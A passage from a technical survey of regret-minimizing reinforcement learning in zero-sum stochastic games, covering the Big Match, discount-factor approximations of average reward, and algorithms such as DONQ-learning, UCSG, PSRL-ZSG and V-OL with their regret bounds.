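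A finite diameter limits the cost of being in a bad state. Take the discounted game, and let the opponent use its optimal stationary policy. A learner in s can travel to a better state s′ and play optimally from there. The journey takes a random time τ, which averages at most D, and no reward on the way is negative. Therefore

V*(s) ≥ E[γ^τ] V*(s′) ≥ γ^D V*(s′) ≥ V*(s′) − D(1−γ)V*(s′) ≥ V*(s′) − D.

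The second inequality holds because the average of γ^τ is at least γ raised to the average of τ. The third holds because γ^D ≥ 1 − D(1−γ), and the last because V* is at most M.

The bound D does not depend on γ, so the differences in discounted value between states stay within D as γ approaches 1, even though the values themselves may grow without limit. Wei and colleagues take the limit of these differences, and of both players' discounted Nash policies, along a sequence of discount factors approaching 1. This gives them h*, with a span of at most D, and a pair of stationary policies that are optimal for the average reward. Along the same sequence, (1−γ)V* approaches J* at every state, so the long-run value does not depend on where the game starts.

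### The Big Match

Without a finite diameter, the learner may have no good stationary policy at all. The standard example is the Big Match, which *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) credits to Gillette in 1957. Play stays in one state until the learner commits, and the reward is then fixed forever:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner commits** | 1 forever | 0 forever |
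| **Learner waits** | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

The value J* is 1/2. The opponent can limit the learner to this average reward by tossing a fair coin at every step, which makes the expected reward at each step 1/2 whatever the learner does.

A stationary policy commits with some fixed probability p at each step. If p is 0, the opponent always plays L and the learner earns nothing. If p is positive, the opponent always plays R, so the learner eventually commits against R and earns nothing from then on. Every stationary policy therefore guarantees a long-run average reward of only 0.

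Renault notes that letting p vary with the step does not help. The opponent can play R until the learner's remaining chance of committing is negligible, and then play L forever. If the learner commits, it almost certainly does so against R; otherwise it waits against L. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that a step counter and a finite memory are still not enough if the opponent can see the memory.

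A learner that uses the full history can do much better. In a strategy from Blackwell and Ferguson (1968), which Renault describes, the learner tracks m, the number of times the opponent has played R minus the number of times it has played L. At each step it commits with probability 1/(m + N + 1)², where N is a fixed whole number. With N = 10, this probability starts at 1/121 and reaches 1 once L is ten ahead. While R is ahead, the learner has received a reward of 1 more than half the time, so it can keep waiting. If L pulls ahead, the learner becomes more likely to commit, and committing against L gives it a reward of 1 at every step from then on. As N grows, the guaranteed average approaches 1/2.

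Discounting hides this difficulty. The discounted value of the Big Match, scaled by 1 − γ, is exactly 1/2 for every γ, as *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) notes. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) gives the optimal discounted policy, under which the learner commits with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ) at each step, or 1/11 at γ = 0.9. Against an opponent that always plays R, the learner then collects ten rewards of 1 on average and nothing afterward. These early rewards give an expected discounted total of 5, half the maximum, but the long-run average is 0.

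Raising γ does not solve the problem. The optimal probability shrinks towards 0 but never reaches it, so every discounted-optimal policy eventually commits against an opponent that always plays R. These policies therefore guarantee nothing in the long run, even though the discounted values equal J*. The Big Match thus has no counterpart to the Blackwell discount factor.

*The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) lists several classes of game in which both players have stationary policies that are optimal for the average reward. These include games in which the players take turns, games in which one player controls all the transitions, and irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do.

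### How close the discounted value is to J*

In a game with finite diameter, Cravic and colleagues prove that at every state s

|J* − (1−γ)V*_γ(s)| ≤ D/M.

Multiplying the discounted value V*_γ by 1 − γ gives a reward per step that differs from the long-run average reward by at most the diameter divided by the effective horizon.

For the lower bound on V*_γ, let the learner use its average-optimal policy μ* in the discounted game, and let the opponent use its discounted Nash policy. By the Bellman equation for J*, a learner using μ* receives an expected reward at each step t of at least

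J* + h*(s_t) − E[h*(s_{t+1})],

whatever the opponent does. Weight each step by γ^t and add them up from t = 0. The J* terms come to M·J*, and the h* terms partly cancel:

Σ γ^t [h*(s_t) − h*(s_{t+1})] = h*(s₀) − (1−γ)[h*(s₁) + γh*(s₂) + γ²h*(s₃) + ⋯].

The weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. The right-hand side is therefore one entry of h* minus a weighted average of entries, so it is at least −sp(h*). Since μ* need not be optimal in the discounted game, V*_γ(s₀) ≥ M·J* − sp(h*).

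For the upper bound, the opponent uses its average-optimal policy ν*, and the learner uses its discounted Nash policy. The matching Bellman equation bounds each expected reward from above, and the same cancellation gives V*_γ(s₀) ≤ M·J* + sp(h*). Dividing both bounds by M and using sp(h*) ≤ D completes the proof.

A two-state cycle gives a simple check of the bound. Neither player has a choice, and the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, so the true average is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the state with reward 1 has discounted value 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and the other has 0.9 times that, or 4.74. The scaled values are 0.526 and 0.474, each off by 0.026. Each state is one step from the other, so D = 1 and the error bound is 0.1.

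| Game, at γ = 0.9 | J* | Scaled discounted values | Largest error | D/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle paying 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.526 and 0.474 | 0.026 | 0.1 |
| Game with states X and Y | 0.333 | 0.345 and 0.310 | 0.023 | 0.2 |

If D is infinite, the error can shrink much more slowly. The game from Renault with an irrational value has a scaled value of 1/(1+√(1−γ)), which tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, with an error of about 1/√M instead of a multiple of 1/M. At γ = 0.99, where M is 100, the scaled value is only 0.909.

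A good approximation of the value does not automatically make the discounted policy good, as the Big Match shows. With a finite diameter, however, the policy is also nearly optimal. If the learner plays its discounted Nash policy, its expected reward at each step is at least V*_γ(s_t) − γE[V*_γ(s_{t+1})], whatever the opponent does. Over a long run these terms cancel in the same way, and the average reward is at least

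(1−γ) × (the smallest entry of V*_γ).

In the Big Match, the smallest entry is 0, which is the value after committing against R. In a game with finite diameter D, every scaled entry is within D/M of J*, so the policy loses at most D/M per step in the long run.

The investment example fits this bound. Suppose the learner can also return from the rewarding state to the start in one step, which makes D equal to 10. Once M exceeds 20, the bound limits the policy's loss to less than 0.5 per step, so the learner has to invest. It begins to invest earlier, when M is about 15. A designer who knows only D would choose a γ that is large enough, but larger than necessary.

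### Regret under a discounted objective

If γ is the true objective, regret should compare discounted values. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, define the regret of a single agent over T steps as

Σ_t [V*(s_t) − V_t(s_t)],

where V_t(s_t) is the expected discounted reward from continuing with the learner's own algorithm from s_t. In a game, V* would be the minimax value.

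This regret has a serious weakness, because s_t is the state that the learner has actually reached. In the hall with two doors, with γ = 0.9, the optimal value of the hall is 9, since the room gives a reward of 1 per step from the second step on. A learner that picks a door by tossing a coin has an expected return of 4.5, so its regret at the first step is 4.5. If it enters the cell, both V* and V_t are 0 from then on, so its total regret stays at 4.5 even if it spends a million steps there without reward. He and colleagues acknowledge that low regret does not ensure that the agent has learned a good policy, and they consider this a fundamental limitation of learning online in discounted problems.

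Liu and Su use a related measure they call γ-regret, which is the sum of (1−γ)V*(s_t) over T steps minus the rewards collected. It equals the other regret divided by M, up to a term of at most M, and has the same weakness when traps exist. But in a game with finite diameter, (1−γ)V*(s_t) is within D/M of J*, so γ-regret and average-reward regret differ by at most DT/M. This connection lets a method such as Cravic and colleagues' DONQ-learning use an artificial discount to pursue long-run reward.

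The two scales explain why published rates for the same algorithm can look different:

| Single-agent result | He and colleagues' regret | γ-regret |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Su's optimistic double Q-learning | Õ(M^2.5 √(SAT)) | Õ(M^1.5 √(SAT)) |
| He and colleagues' value iteration | Õ(M^1.5 √(SAT)) | Õ(M^0.5 √(SAT)) |
| Lower bound by He and colleagues | M^1.5 √(SAT) | M^0.5 √(SAT) |

The algorithm of He and colleagues performs one round of value iteration with estimated probabilities at each step, and its optimism bonus depends on the observed variance of the next state's value. That value can be as large as M, so its variance can be of order M² at a single step, but the average variance over a whole run is only of order M. The bonuses therefore sum to about √(M·SAT). Every bad action lowers the discounted reward counted from the current step and from each of roughly the M steps before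 it, which multiplies the sum by M and gives M^1.5 √(SAT).

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, but the rate applies only to very long runs. The result from He and colleagues requires T to be at least of order S³A²M⁴. With ten states, ten actions and M = 10, this is about a billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Optimism matters here, as it did in episodic games. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves the first regret bound for ordinary Q-learning without a bonus in discounted problems. The agent sometimes acts at random, but less often over time. Its regret grows almost as fast as T^(9/10), compared with √T for optimistic methods.

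For games, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Two-Player Markov Games*, analyse an optimistic form of Nash Q-learning in discounted games with alternating turns. Their regret adds up the absolute difference between V* and the value of the policies in use. It is at most of order

SA·M⁶/g × log(SATM/g),

where g is the smallest nonzero difference between the value of a state and the value of an action there. A player that is not using an optimal action loses at least g, and the number of steps at which the algorithm's estimates are that far off grows only logarithmically with T. With simultaneous moves, optimal play may be random, and this way of counting mistakes no longer works.

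The bound applies only to self-play, so it does not cover an arbitrary opponent. The formula for the learning rate also contains g, which a learner would not normally know.

Another approach is to cut off the discounted game after a fixed number of steps and use a method for finite games. At γ = 0.9, the rewards after the first 66 steps are worth less than 0.01 in total. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) uses this idea to approximate equilibria by extending finite-horizon regret guarantees to discounted games.

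### Choosing the discount factor without knowing the span

When γ is used only to approximate the long-run average reward, a small M distorts the objective, while a large M makes values harder to estimate. The distortion is at most sp(h*)/M, so the best M depends on the span sp(h*), which the designer does not usually know.

Estimating the span first does not work in general. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, recall that estimating it even to within a constant factor can require more samples than any polynomial in S, A and the span. One can estimate the diameter instead, but it can be arbitrarily larger than the span.

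Zurek and Chen avoid the problem for a single agent with a simulator. Their algorithm draws n samples of the next state for every state and action, and then tries each power of two between √n and n as the effective horizon. For n = 10,000 there are only seven candidates, from 128 to 8,192. For each one, the algorithm solves the estimated discounted problem and computes a lower bound on the resulting policy's long-run average:

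(1−γ) × (smallest estimated value) − c√((span of the estimated values + 1)/n),

where c is a logarithmic factor and tiny terms are left out. It keeps the policy with the highest lower bound. The first term is the guarantee derived above for a discounted policy, and the second allows for sampling error. Both depend only on quantities that the algorithm has computed, so it never needs the true span. The policy's average is within order √((sp(h*)+1)/n) of the best possible, up to logarithms, which is the best rate that any method could achieve even if it knew the span.

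Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, remove the remaining logarithmic gaps. They study the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated problem. With a discount factor tuned to a known upper bound U on sp(h*) + 1, this method finds a policy within ε of the best average reward using order SAU·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Solving the average-reward problem without a discount takes order SAD·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples and doesn't require knowing D in advance. A matching lower bound shows that these rates are optimal up to constant factors when the algorithm fixes its sampling plan in advance.

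Without a simulator, the agent can't undo the consequences of its exploration. The 2025 paper reports that Boone and Zhang (2024) achieved a regret bound based on the span without knowing the span in advance. But their method appears to need at least order S⁴⁰A²⁰sp(h*)¹⁰ steps to reach the optimal rate, which is about 10¹⁸ with two states, two actions and a span of 1.

These results all concern a single agent and do not carry over directly to a learner facing an opponent. The guarantee for a discounted policy also holds in games, so a learner could in principle compare discount factors in a similar way. But the data are harder to collect in a game, because a simulator provides samples for every action, whereas an opponent decides which of its own actions the learner sees.

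Wei and colleagues point out that in a game, the bias function under the policies actually in use can have a span above D if the opponent does not play a best response. For a single agent's best policy, the span cannot exceed D, because otherwise the agent could do better by first travelling to a good state. The same argument works in a game if the opponent plays a best response.

Wei and colleagues' algorithm plans directly for the average reward and does not take the diameter D as an input, although its regret bound depends on D. It must observe the opponent's actions and estimate the transition probabilities. DONQ-learning, which stores only value estimates and uses an artificial discount, needs an upper bound on D in advance.

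## Learning for the long run through an artificial discount

Optimistic Q-learning sets its initial table entries to the highest total reward an episode can give. In an endless game the total reward can grow without limit, but discounting caps it at M = 1/(1−γ). Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, used an artificial discount in this way for a single agent. Cravic and colleagues extended the idea to games with DONQ-learning (decentralized optimistic Nash Q-learning), where "decentralized" means that the learner controls only one player.

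DONQ-learning is model-free, meaning that it stores value estimates without estimating the transition probabilities. The learner must see the opponent's actions. To set its parameters, it also needs the number of steps T and an upper bound D on the diameter.

### The algorithm

The designer chooses M and an allowed chance of failure δ, and sets γ = 1 − 1/M. The learner then proceeds as follows.

1. Before the first step, set every entry Q(s,a,b), every entry Q↓(s,a,b) of a second table and every value V(s) to M. Set every mix μ(s) to uniform.
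2. In the current state s, draw an action a from μ(s).
3. Observe the opponent's action b, the reward r and the next state s′. Let τ be the number of times that play has now reached (s,a,b).
4. Update Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α_τ) Q(s,a,b) + α_τ [r + γV(s′) + β_τ].
5. Lower Q↓(s,a,b) to the new Q(s,a,b) if that is smaller. Otherwise leave it alone.
6. Solve the matrix game Q↓(s,·,·). Store its optimal mix as μ(s) and its value as V(s), and continue from s′.

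The learning rate is α_τ = (M+1)/(M+τ), the rate from episodic Q-learning with M in place of H. The bonus is

β_τ = 2D√(M log(2T/δ)/τ).

A discounted game looks the same at every step, so the learner uses one table instead of the H tables of Q-OL. At each step, it solves a single matrix game at the state it has just left and leaves the values and mixed strategies of all other states unchanged.

The algorithm keeps a second table, Q↓, because the raw estimate Q can rise. After the first visit to an entry, Q is r + γM plus a large bonus. This sum is usually far above M, although no true value exceeds M. Q↓ excludes such increases, so it never rises. The regret proof uses this property twice.

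The bonus is smaller than a direct translation from the episodic case would give. Q-OL's bonus is of order H√(H/t), where the first H appears because future values range from 0 to H. The corresponding range here would be M, but a sample is random only in which next state the game draws, and in a game with diameter D the true values V* of any two states differ by at most D. The first factor can therefore be D, which stays fixed as M grows.

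As in Q-OL, the bonuses outweigh the sampling noise with high probability, so the estimates stay above the truth. Call the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value its excess. After τ visits, the excess of an entry is γ times a weighted average of the excesses V − V* at the next states, plus between 0 and 6D√(M log(2T/δ)/τ) from noise and bonuses together. (To cover all entries at once, the logarithm should strictly also contain SAB, which makes little difference.)

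### Four sources of regret

Let q_t be the average of the true Q* at state s_t under the mixes that both players use at step t. Let ζ_t be the average excess of the estimated entries under those same mixes, minus the excess of the entry that the players actually reach. Cravic and colleagues split the regret at each step into four parts:

J* − r_t = [J* − (1−γ)V*(s_t)] + [V*(s_t) − q_t − ζ_t] + [q_t − r_t − γV*(s_t)] + ζ_t.

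Everything that the right-hand side adds to J* − r_t cancels.

The first part is the loss from optimizing the discounted objective instead of the long-run one. In a game with diameter D, this loss is at most D/M per step, so at most DT/M over T steps.

The second part is the price of learning. The learner plays the optimal mix for its estimated matrix, so the entries of that matrix average at least V(s_t) under the two players' mixes, whatever the opponent does. It follows that V*(s_t) − q_t is at most the average excess of the entries minus the excess of V at s_t. Subtracting ζ_t replaces the average excess by the excess of the entry played. That entry inherits its excess from bonuses and from earlier excesses at next states, so, leaving small terms aside,

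second part ≤ 6D√(M log(2T/δ)/τ) + γ × (weighted average of earlier excesses) − (excess of V at s_t).

Now add this up over all steps. Each earlier excess keeps affecting its entry on later visits, with total weight at most 1 + 1/M. The discount multiplies this by γ, and

γ(1 + 1/M) = (1 − 1/M)(1 + 1/M) = 1 − 1/M² ≤ 1.

Each excess at a next state s_{t+1} therefore enters the sum with a plus sign and weight at most 1, and then with a minus sign and weight 1 at step t + 1, when play is in that state. The two cancel except for any drop in V(s_{t+1}) in between. Since V never rises, these drops total at most M per state. The remaining terms are the bonuses and one-off terms of order SABM. The bonuses add up over the SAB entries as they do in a matrix game, to at most 12D√(SABMT log(2T/δ)).

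In Q-OL the same weights add up to 1 + 1/H, and no discount shrinks them. The extra 1/H breaks the proof against an opponent that plays badly for a long time and then improves. DONQ-learning doesn't have this extra term, so its guarantee covers such opponents. The learner still reacts late when the opponent's play changes, but M grows with T, so the learner forgets faster and can lose a smaller share of the run this way.

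By the Bellman equation, Q* equals r + γPV*, so the third part consists of random variation from drawing actions and next states, which is zero on average, plus the terms γ[V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)]. These terms telescope over the run to at most D. The third part is of order D√T, up to logarithms.

The fourth part, the sum of ζ_t, measures how far the excess at the entries the players reached differs from the average. Its mean is zero because the players fix their mixes before either draws an action. A single ζ_t could be as large as 2M, and the standard bound on such sums is 2M√(2T log(2/δ)). This part has no counterpart for a single agent, who takes the action with the highest estimate.

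| Part | Total over T steps |
|---|---|
| Approximating the average by a discount | DT/M |
| Learning the discounted game | 12D√(SABMT log(2T/δ)), plus order SABM |
| Noise in the Bellman equation | Order D√T |
| Luck in which entries the players reach | 0 on average, at most 2M√(2T log(2/δ)) with high probability |

### Choosing the effective horizon

For expected regret the fourth part drops out, and the choice of M is between T/M and √(MT). These are equal when M is of order T^(1/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3). Cravic and colleagues take δ = 1/T and M = (T/(SABL))^(1/3), where L = log(2T²). Their corollary then gives the leading term of the expected regret as

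D(SABL)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The factor in front should be 13. With this M, the approximation contributes exactly the amount shown, and learning contributes 12 times as much because its bound has a factor of 12. The rate is unaffected, but the constant matters because it affects when the guarantee is informative.

In a small game with five states, three actions per player and D = 5, SAB = 45. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret never exceeds T, and a bound above T is uninformative. The leading terms fall below T only when T reaches 13³D³ × SABL, which is about 5 × 10⁸ steps. At that point M = 13D = 65 and γ is about 0.985. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, the learner needs about 7 × 10¹¹ steps.

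Learning takes this long because of the bonus. As long as every V(s) is 65, each sample is γ × 65 = 64 plus a reward and a bonus, so no entry can fall below 65 until its bonus is below 1. With these parameters, that takes at least 265,000 visits to the entry. Until some entry has had that many, all the matrices are flat and the learner has learned nothing about how to play. A practitioner would probably use a much smaller bonus and give up the guarantee.

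A better choice of M improves the bound somewhat. At the break-even point, the learning term makes up 12/13 of the bound, so M is too large. Minimising the sum of the two terms gives M = (T/(36·SABL))^(1/3), which reduces the constant from 13 to about 9.9. The break-even point is then about 2 × 10⁸ steps, with M = 15 and γ = 0.933.

### Average luck and bad luck

A bound on expected regret is weaker in a game than for a single agent. Nash-value regret can be far below zero, so a learner can have zero expected regret even if its regret is −T/4 in half of its runs and T/4 in the other half. A high-probability bound rules this out.

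Such a bound has to include the fourth part, which grows as M√T. With M of order T^(1/3) this would be T^(5/6). Cravic and colleagues therefore choose M of order T^(1/4), which balances T/M against M√T and gives regret of order √D·T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. The learning term grows only as T^(5/8) for this M. (Here too the corollary omits a constant, 1 + 2√2, or about 3.8.)

In the small game, the difference between the two rates hardly matters. With T = 5 × 10⁸, M = 65 and a 1% chance that the fourth part exceeds its limit, that part adds less than 10 million to the bound, about 2% of T. If the designer instead uses the M that is best for the high-probability bound, the terms of order T^(3/4) take more than 10¹⁹ steps to exceed the learning term.

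Cravic and colleagues are unsure whether the slower rate is real or an artefact of their proof. They point out that if the opponent never uses some action, the entries for it stay at M, so the excess can remain of order M. But ζ_t is a difference between excesses, so it is small if all the entries are too high by similar amounts.

A small change to the algorithm guarantees this. Before solving the matrix game at a state, the learner can cap its entries at D + 1 above the lowest V in any state. The capped entries never fall below Q*, because no Q* exceeds the lowest V* by more than D + 1. They also cannot be much lower than the lowest V, since every sample includes γ times some V, and γV is at least V − 1. All the estimated entries then lie within about D + 2 of one another, as the true ones do, so ζ_t is of order D and its sum is of order D√T. The rest of the proof still holds, since the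 capped estimates are still upper bounds and no larger than before. With this cap, regret of order T^(2/3) also holds with high probability. It is unclear whether the original algorithm achieves this too.

### Estimating the game instead

DONQ-learning had two predecessors for the same problem, both model-based. They count how often each next state follows each state and pair of actions, estimate the game from these counts, and plan with the estimate. The first, UCSG (upper confidence stochastic game algorithm), comes from the 2017 paper by Wei and colleagues on stochastic games and works in phases.

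At the start of each phase, UCSG builds a confidence set around each estimated transition distribution, allowing a total error of about √(2S log(1/δ₁)/n) after n visits, where δ₁ is a small failure probability. With high probability, the true game lies within these sets. The learner picks the game within them that has the highest minimax value, and plays an optimal stationary policy for that game until the number of visits to some state and action pair has doubled. There are at most SAB log₂T phases.

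UCSG finds the best game permitted by the confidence sets by solving a larger game, in which the learner chooses both its action and the transition probabilities within those sets. It uses Shapley's iteration without a discount, and stops when the values change by almost the same amount at every state from one round to the next. Without a discount, the iteration might never reach that point. For example, in a game that alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, the change in each state's value alternates too. UCSG avoids this by averaging each new set of values with the old one.

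Wei and colleagues prove two regret bounds that hold with high probability. They write A for the number of joint actions, which is AB in this report's notation. If every pair of stationary policies reaches every state within D steps on average, regret is Õ(D³S⁵AB + DS√(ABT)). In the small game, the first term alone is about 3.5 million before constants. Under the weaker assumption of finite diameter, which DONQ-learning uses, regret is Õ((DS²ABT²)^(1/3)). UCSG greatly improved on R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm from 2002 that required a quantity similar to D as an input.

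UCSG's second bound grows as T^(2/3), like DONQ-learning's, and for a similar reason. The proof (though not the algorithm) divides the run into blocks of H steps. This adds DT/H to the bound because a block only approximates an endless game, and S√(HABT) because the estimated transitions are inaccurate. The best H is again of order T^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, DONQ-learning's expected-regret bound is D^(2/3)/S^(1/3) times UCSG's, so it is smaller only when the number of states S exceeds D².

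#### Posterior sampling

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, replace optimism with random draws. Their algorithm, PSRL-ZSG, starts from a prior distribution over possible games and updates it after every step. It draws a game from the current distribution and plays an optimal policy for that game. It draws again when the visits to some entry have doubled, or when the current draw has lasted one step longer than the previous one. The learner knows in advance the rewards and an upper bound U on the span of the bias function.

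The Bayesian regret is Õ(US√(ABT)) in games with finite diameter. The proof reaches √T because it never approximates the endless game. Suppose the learner plays an optimal policy for the drawn game, which has value J, bias function h and transition probabilities P̃. By the Bellman equation, whatever the opponent does at step t, J − r_t is on average at most

P̃h(s_t,a_t,b_t) − h(s_t).

If P̃ were correct, these terms would cancel from one step to the next, leaving noise of order U√T and at most U for each new draw. At each step, the error in P̃ adds at most U times its size, which is about √(S/n) after n visits. Summed over all steps and SAB entries, this is about US√(ABT). With U = 5 in the small game, the explicit bound falls below T after about 10⁸ steps and below a tenth of T after about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ steps, which is about a fiftieth of the number DONQ-learning needs.

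However, a bound on Bayesian regret does not bound the regret in every game. Bayesian regret is an average over games drawn from the prior, against an opponent whose strategy may depend on the history but not on which game was drawn. The matrix game in which Thompson sampling (another name for posterior sampling) fails is an example. Its value is 0 if the unknown entry r is 1 and −1/2 if r is −1, which averages to −1/4. The learner also earns an average of −1/4 per round against an opponent that always plays action 2, so its Bayesian regret is zero. Yet in the game with r = 1, it loses a quarter of a point per round forever.

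An opponent that knows r can exploit this by always playing action 2 when r = 1 and mixing evenly when r = −1. The learner then has a regret of 1/4 per round in the first game and none in the second, so its average regret is 1/8 per round and never shrinks. The rewards are unknown in this example, but the same thing happens with known rewards if the learner does not know whether the uncertain entry leads to a state with reward 1 or to one with reward −1. Occasional random jumps between states keep the diameter finite in that version. PSRL-ZSG's guarantee therefore covers an opponent that adapts, but not one that knows the game better than the learner does.

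Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues suggest that their analysis could also help optimistic algorithms, and it appears to apply to UCSG. The analysis requires a game whose value is at least J*, a policy that satisfies the Bellman inequality in that game against every reply, and values with a bounded span. UCSG's planner provides all three, up to a small error. The game it chooses is at least as good as the true one, and Wei and colleagues prove that the planner's values have a span of at most D. The same steps then give regret of Õ(DS√(ABT)) with high probability, assuming only finite diameter, even against an opponent that knows the game. Neither paper states this bound. If it is correct, the T^(2/3) rate was a limitation of UCSG's original proof, and model-based learning has a clearly better dependence on T than DONQ-learning.

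| | Regret with finite diameter | Kind of guarantee | Numbers to store | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONQ-learning | Õ(D(SAB)^(1/3) T^(2/3)) | Expected | Order SAB | T and a bound on D |
| UCSG, as published | Õ((DS²ABT²)^(1/3)) | High probability | Order S²AB | T |
| PSRL-ZSG | Õ(US√(ABT)) | Bayesian | Order S²AB | Rewards, prior, bound on span |

No algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT), because a game in which the opponent has one action is a single-agent problem, for which this lower bound holds.

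#### Memory and computation

DONQ-learning's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. With 1,000 states and ten actions per player, each of its tables has 100,000 entries, whereas a full record of transitions can need up to 100 million counts. Each step also takes a small, steady amount of computation, because the algorithm solves a single matrix game whose size does not depend on the number of states.

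Over a whole run, though, DONQ-learning does not always compute less. In the small game, it solves 5 × 10⁸ matrix games in 5 × 10⁸ steps. UCSG plans at most about 1,300 times in that many steps, and each round of its iteration searches the confidence sets and then solves five matrix games, one per state. It would need about 77,000 rounds per plan to solve as many matrix games as DONQ-learning. PSRL-ZSG may plan far more often than UCSG, up to about 950,000 times. The comparison with UCSG becomes more favourable to DONQ-learning in large games, because UCSG has more phases and does more work in each round as the number of states increases.

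### Faster rates for one agent

The single-agent algorithm from 2019 is DONQ-learning without the opponent, so it takes a maximum over actions instead of solving a matrix game. Its regret is Õ(sp(h*)(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3)). It was the first model-free single-agent method to achieve sublinear regret while assuming little more than that every state can be reached from every other. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues noted that model-based methods already had regret of order √T, and left open whether a model-free method could match them.

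Their own paper contains a partial answer, an algorithm that runs an adversarial bandit method in each state and achieves √T regret when every policy keeps visiting every state. Exploration enhanced Q-learning, by Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and colleagues (2020), drops this condition but assumes access to an increasingly accurate estimate of the optimal average reward. Zhang and Xie (2023), in *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, needed neither assumption and obtained regret of Õ(S⁵A²sp(h*)√T). Their algorithm counts some transitions between pairs of states, but few enough that it still qualifies as model-free.

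Agrawal and Agrawal (2025), in *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning*, consider that method closer in spirit to a model-based one. Their own algorithm keeps the form of Q-learning but uses no discount. It assumes that there is a state that every policy reaches within N steps on average, wherever it starts. The agent does not need to know which state this is. In a queue, for example, it could be the state in which nobody is waiting.

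Without a discount, value iteration may not bring the estimates closer to the true values. In the two-state cycle, suppose the estimate is too high by 4 at one state and correct at the other. One round of iteration swaps the two errors (apart from a constant that affects both states equally), and the next round swaps them back. The average of the two rounds is too high by 2 at both states, so the difference between the states is correct, and the agent needs only this difference to choose well. Agrawal and Agrawal prove that averaging the first N rounds always shrinks the span of the error when a frequently visited state exists. Their algorithm estimates the N rounds with N tables. At each step, it picks one table at random and takes the best action in it.

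The regret is Õ(N⁵S√(AT)), and the factor N⁵ makes this bound large. With five states, three actions, and N and the span both equal to 5, the bound is about 27,000√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 12T^(2/3) for the 2019 algorithm. The newer bound is smaller only after about 10²⁰ steps. Model-based methods have better theoretical bounds. Boone and Zhang's *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) reports an efficient algorithm with the optimal rate, √(sp(h*)SAT) up to logarithms.

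*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) studies an older undiscounted method that keeps its estimates bounded by subtracting a reference value at each update. It too is for a single agent.

### Games since 2023

Cravic and colleagues asked whether a model-free learner could reach √T regret in games with finite diameter. No later paper appears to have answered this question or improved on their bound for average reward against an arbitrary opponent.

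Averaging several rounds of value iteration looks promising. The contraction carries over to games if some state comes up often whatever both players do, because val, like a maximum, never enlarges differences. In the game with states X and Y, X is such a state. Learning the averages from play is difficult, however, because a single agent can try all its own actions, but an opponent may avoid some columns of a matrix for as long as it likes. The estimates then need not approach the true values.

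Recent work on games has mostly changed the problem instead. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) applies the Bayesian approach to games that restart, and the √K bound of Liu and colleagues for uninformed games is also for the episodic setting. Other papers keep the average-reward criterion but restrict the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the recent rounds of a repeated matrix game as the state, as Masoumian and Wright do for opponents with a fixed rule. It assumes that both players have limited memory and that the opponent changes its strategy slowly. Such assumptions let the learner aim for more than the minimax value, but they exclude the opponents DONQ-learning was designed for.

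## Learning when the opponent's actions are hidden

Q-OL and DONQ-learning need the opponent's action b to select which entry of the table Q(s,a,b) to update. A learner that cannot observe b can instead store one value per state and choose its actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, such as Exp3, run separately in each state. Bai and colleagues proposed this method, V-learning, for self-play in 2020. Tian and colleagues then adapted it to arbitrary opponents. Their version, V-OL, was the first algorithm with sublinear Nash-value regret in uninformed games.

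### One value per state

For every step h and state s, V-OL stores a value V_h(s), a mix of actions μ_h(s), and an average loss Λ_h(s,a) for each of the learner's own actions.

1. Before the first episode, set every value to H, every average loss to 0 and every mix to uniform.
2. At step h in state s, draw an action a from μ_h(s). Observe the reward r and the next state s′. Let t be the number of visits to s at step h, including this one.
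3. Compute y = r + min{V_{h+1}(s′), H − h}, the reward now plus the estimated future reward.
4. Update V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t (y + β_t).
5. Give the action played a loss of (H − y)/(μ_h(a|s) + ρ_t), and every other action a loss of 0. Average these losses into Λ_h(s,·) at the same rate α_t.
6. Set the new probability of each action in s proportional to exp(−ρ_t Λ_h(s,a)/α_t).

The learning rate is α_t = (GH+1)/(GH+t), where G ≥ 1 controls how fast the learner forgets. The bonus β_t is of order √(GH³A/t), and ρ_t = √(GH log A/(At)). (The pseudocode of Tian and colleagues leaves out the cap H − h in step 3, but their proof relies on a bandit bound for losses between 0 and H, and without the cap the early losses would be negative.)

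Step 5 uses importance weighting, as in Exp3, but with losses instead of rewards. Actions the learner did not play get an estimated loss of 0, the best possible, so the learner returns to neglected actions without mixing in uniform play. The small term ρ_t keeps the estimate from becoming too large when the learner plays an unlikely action.

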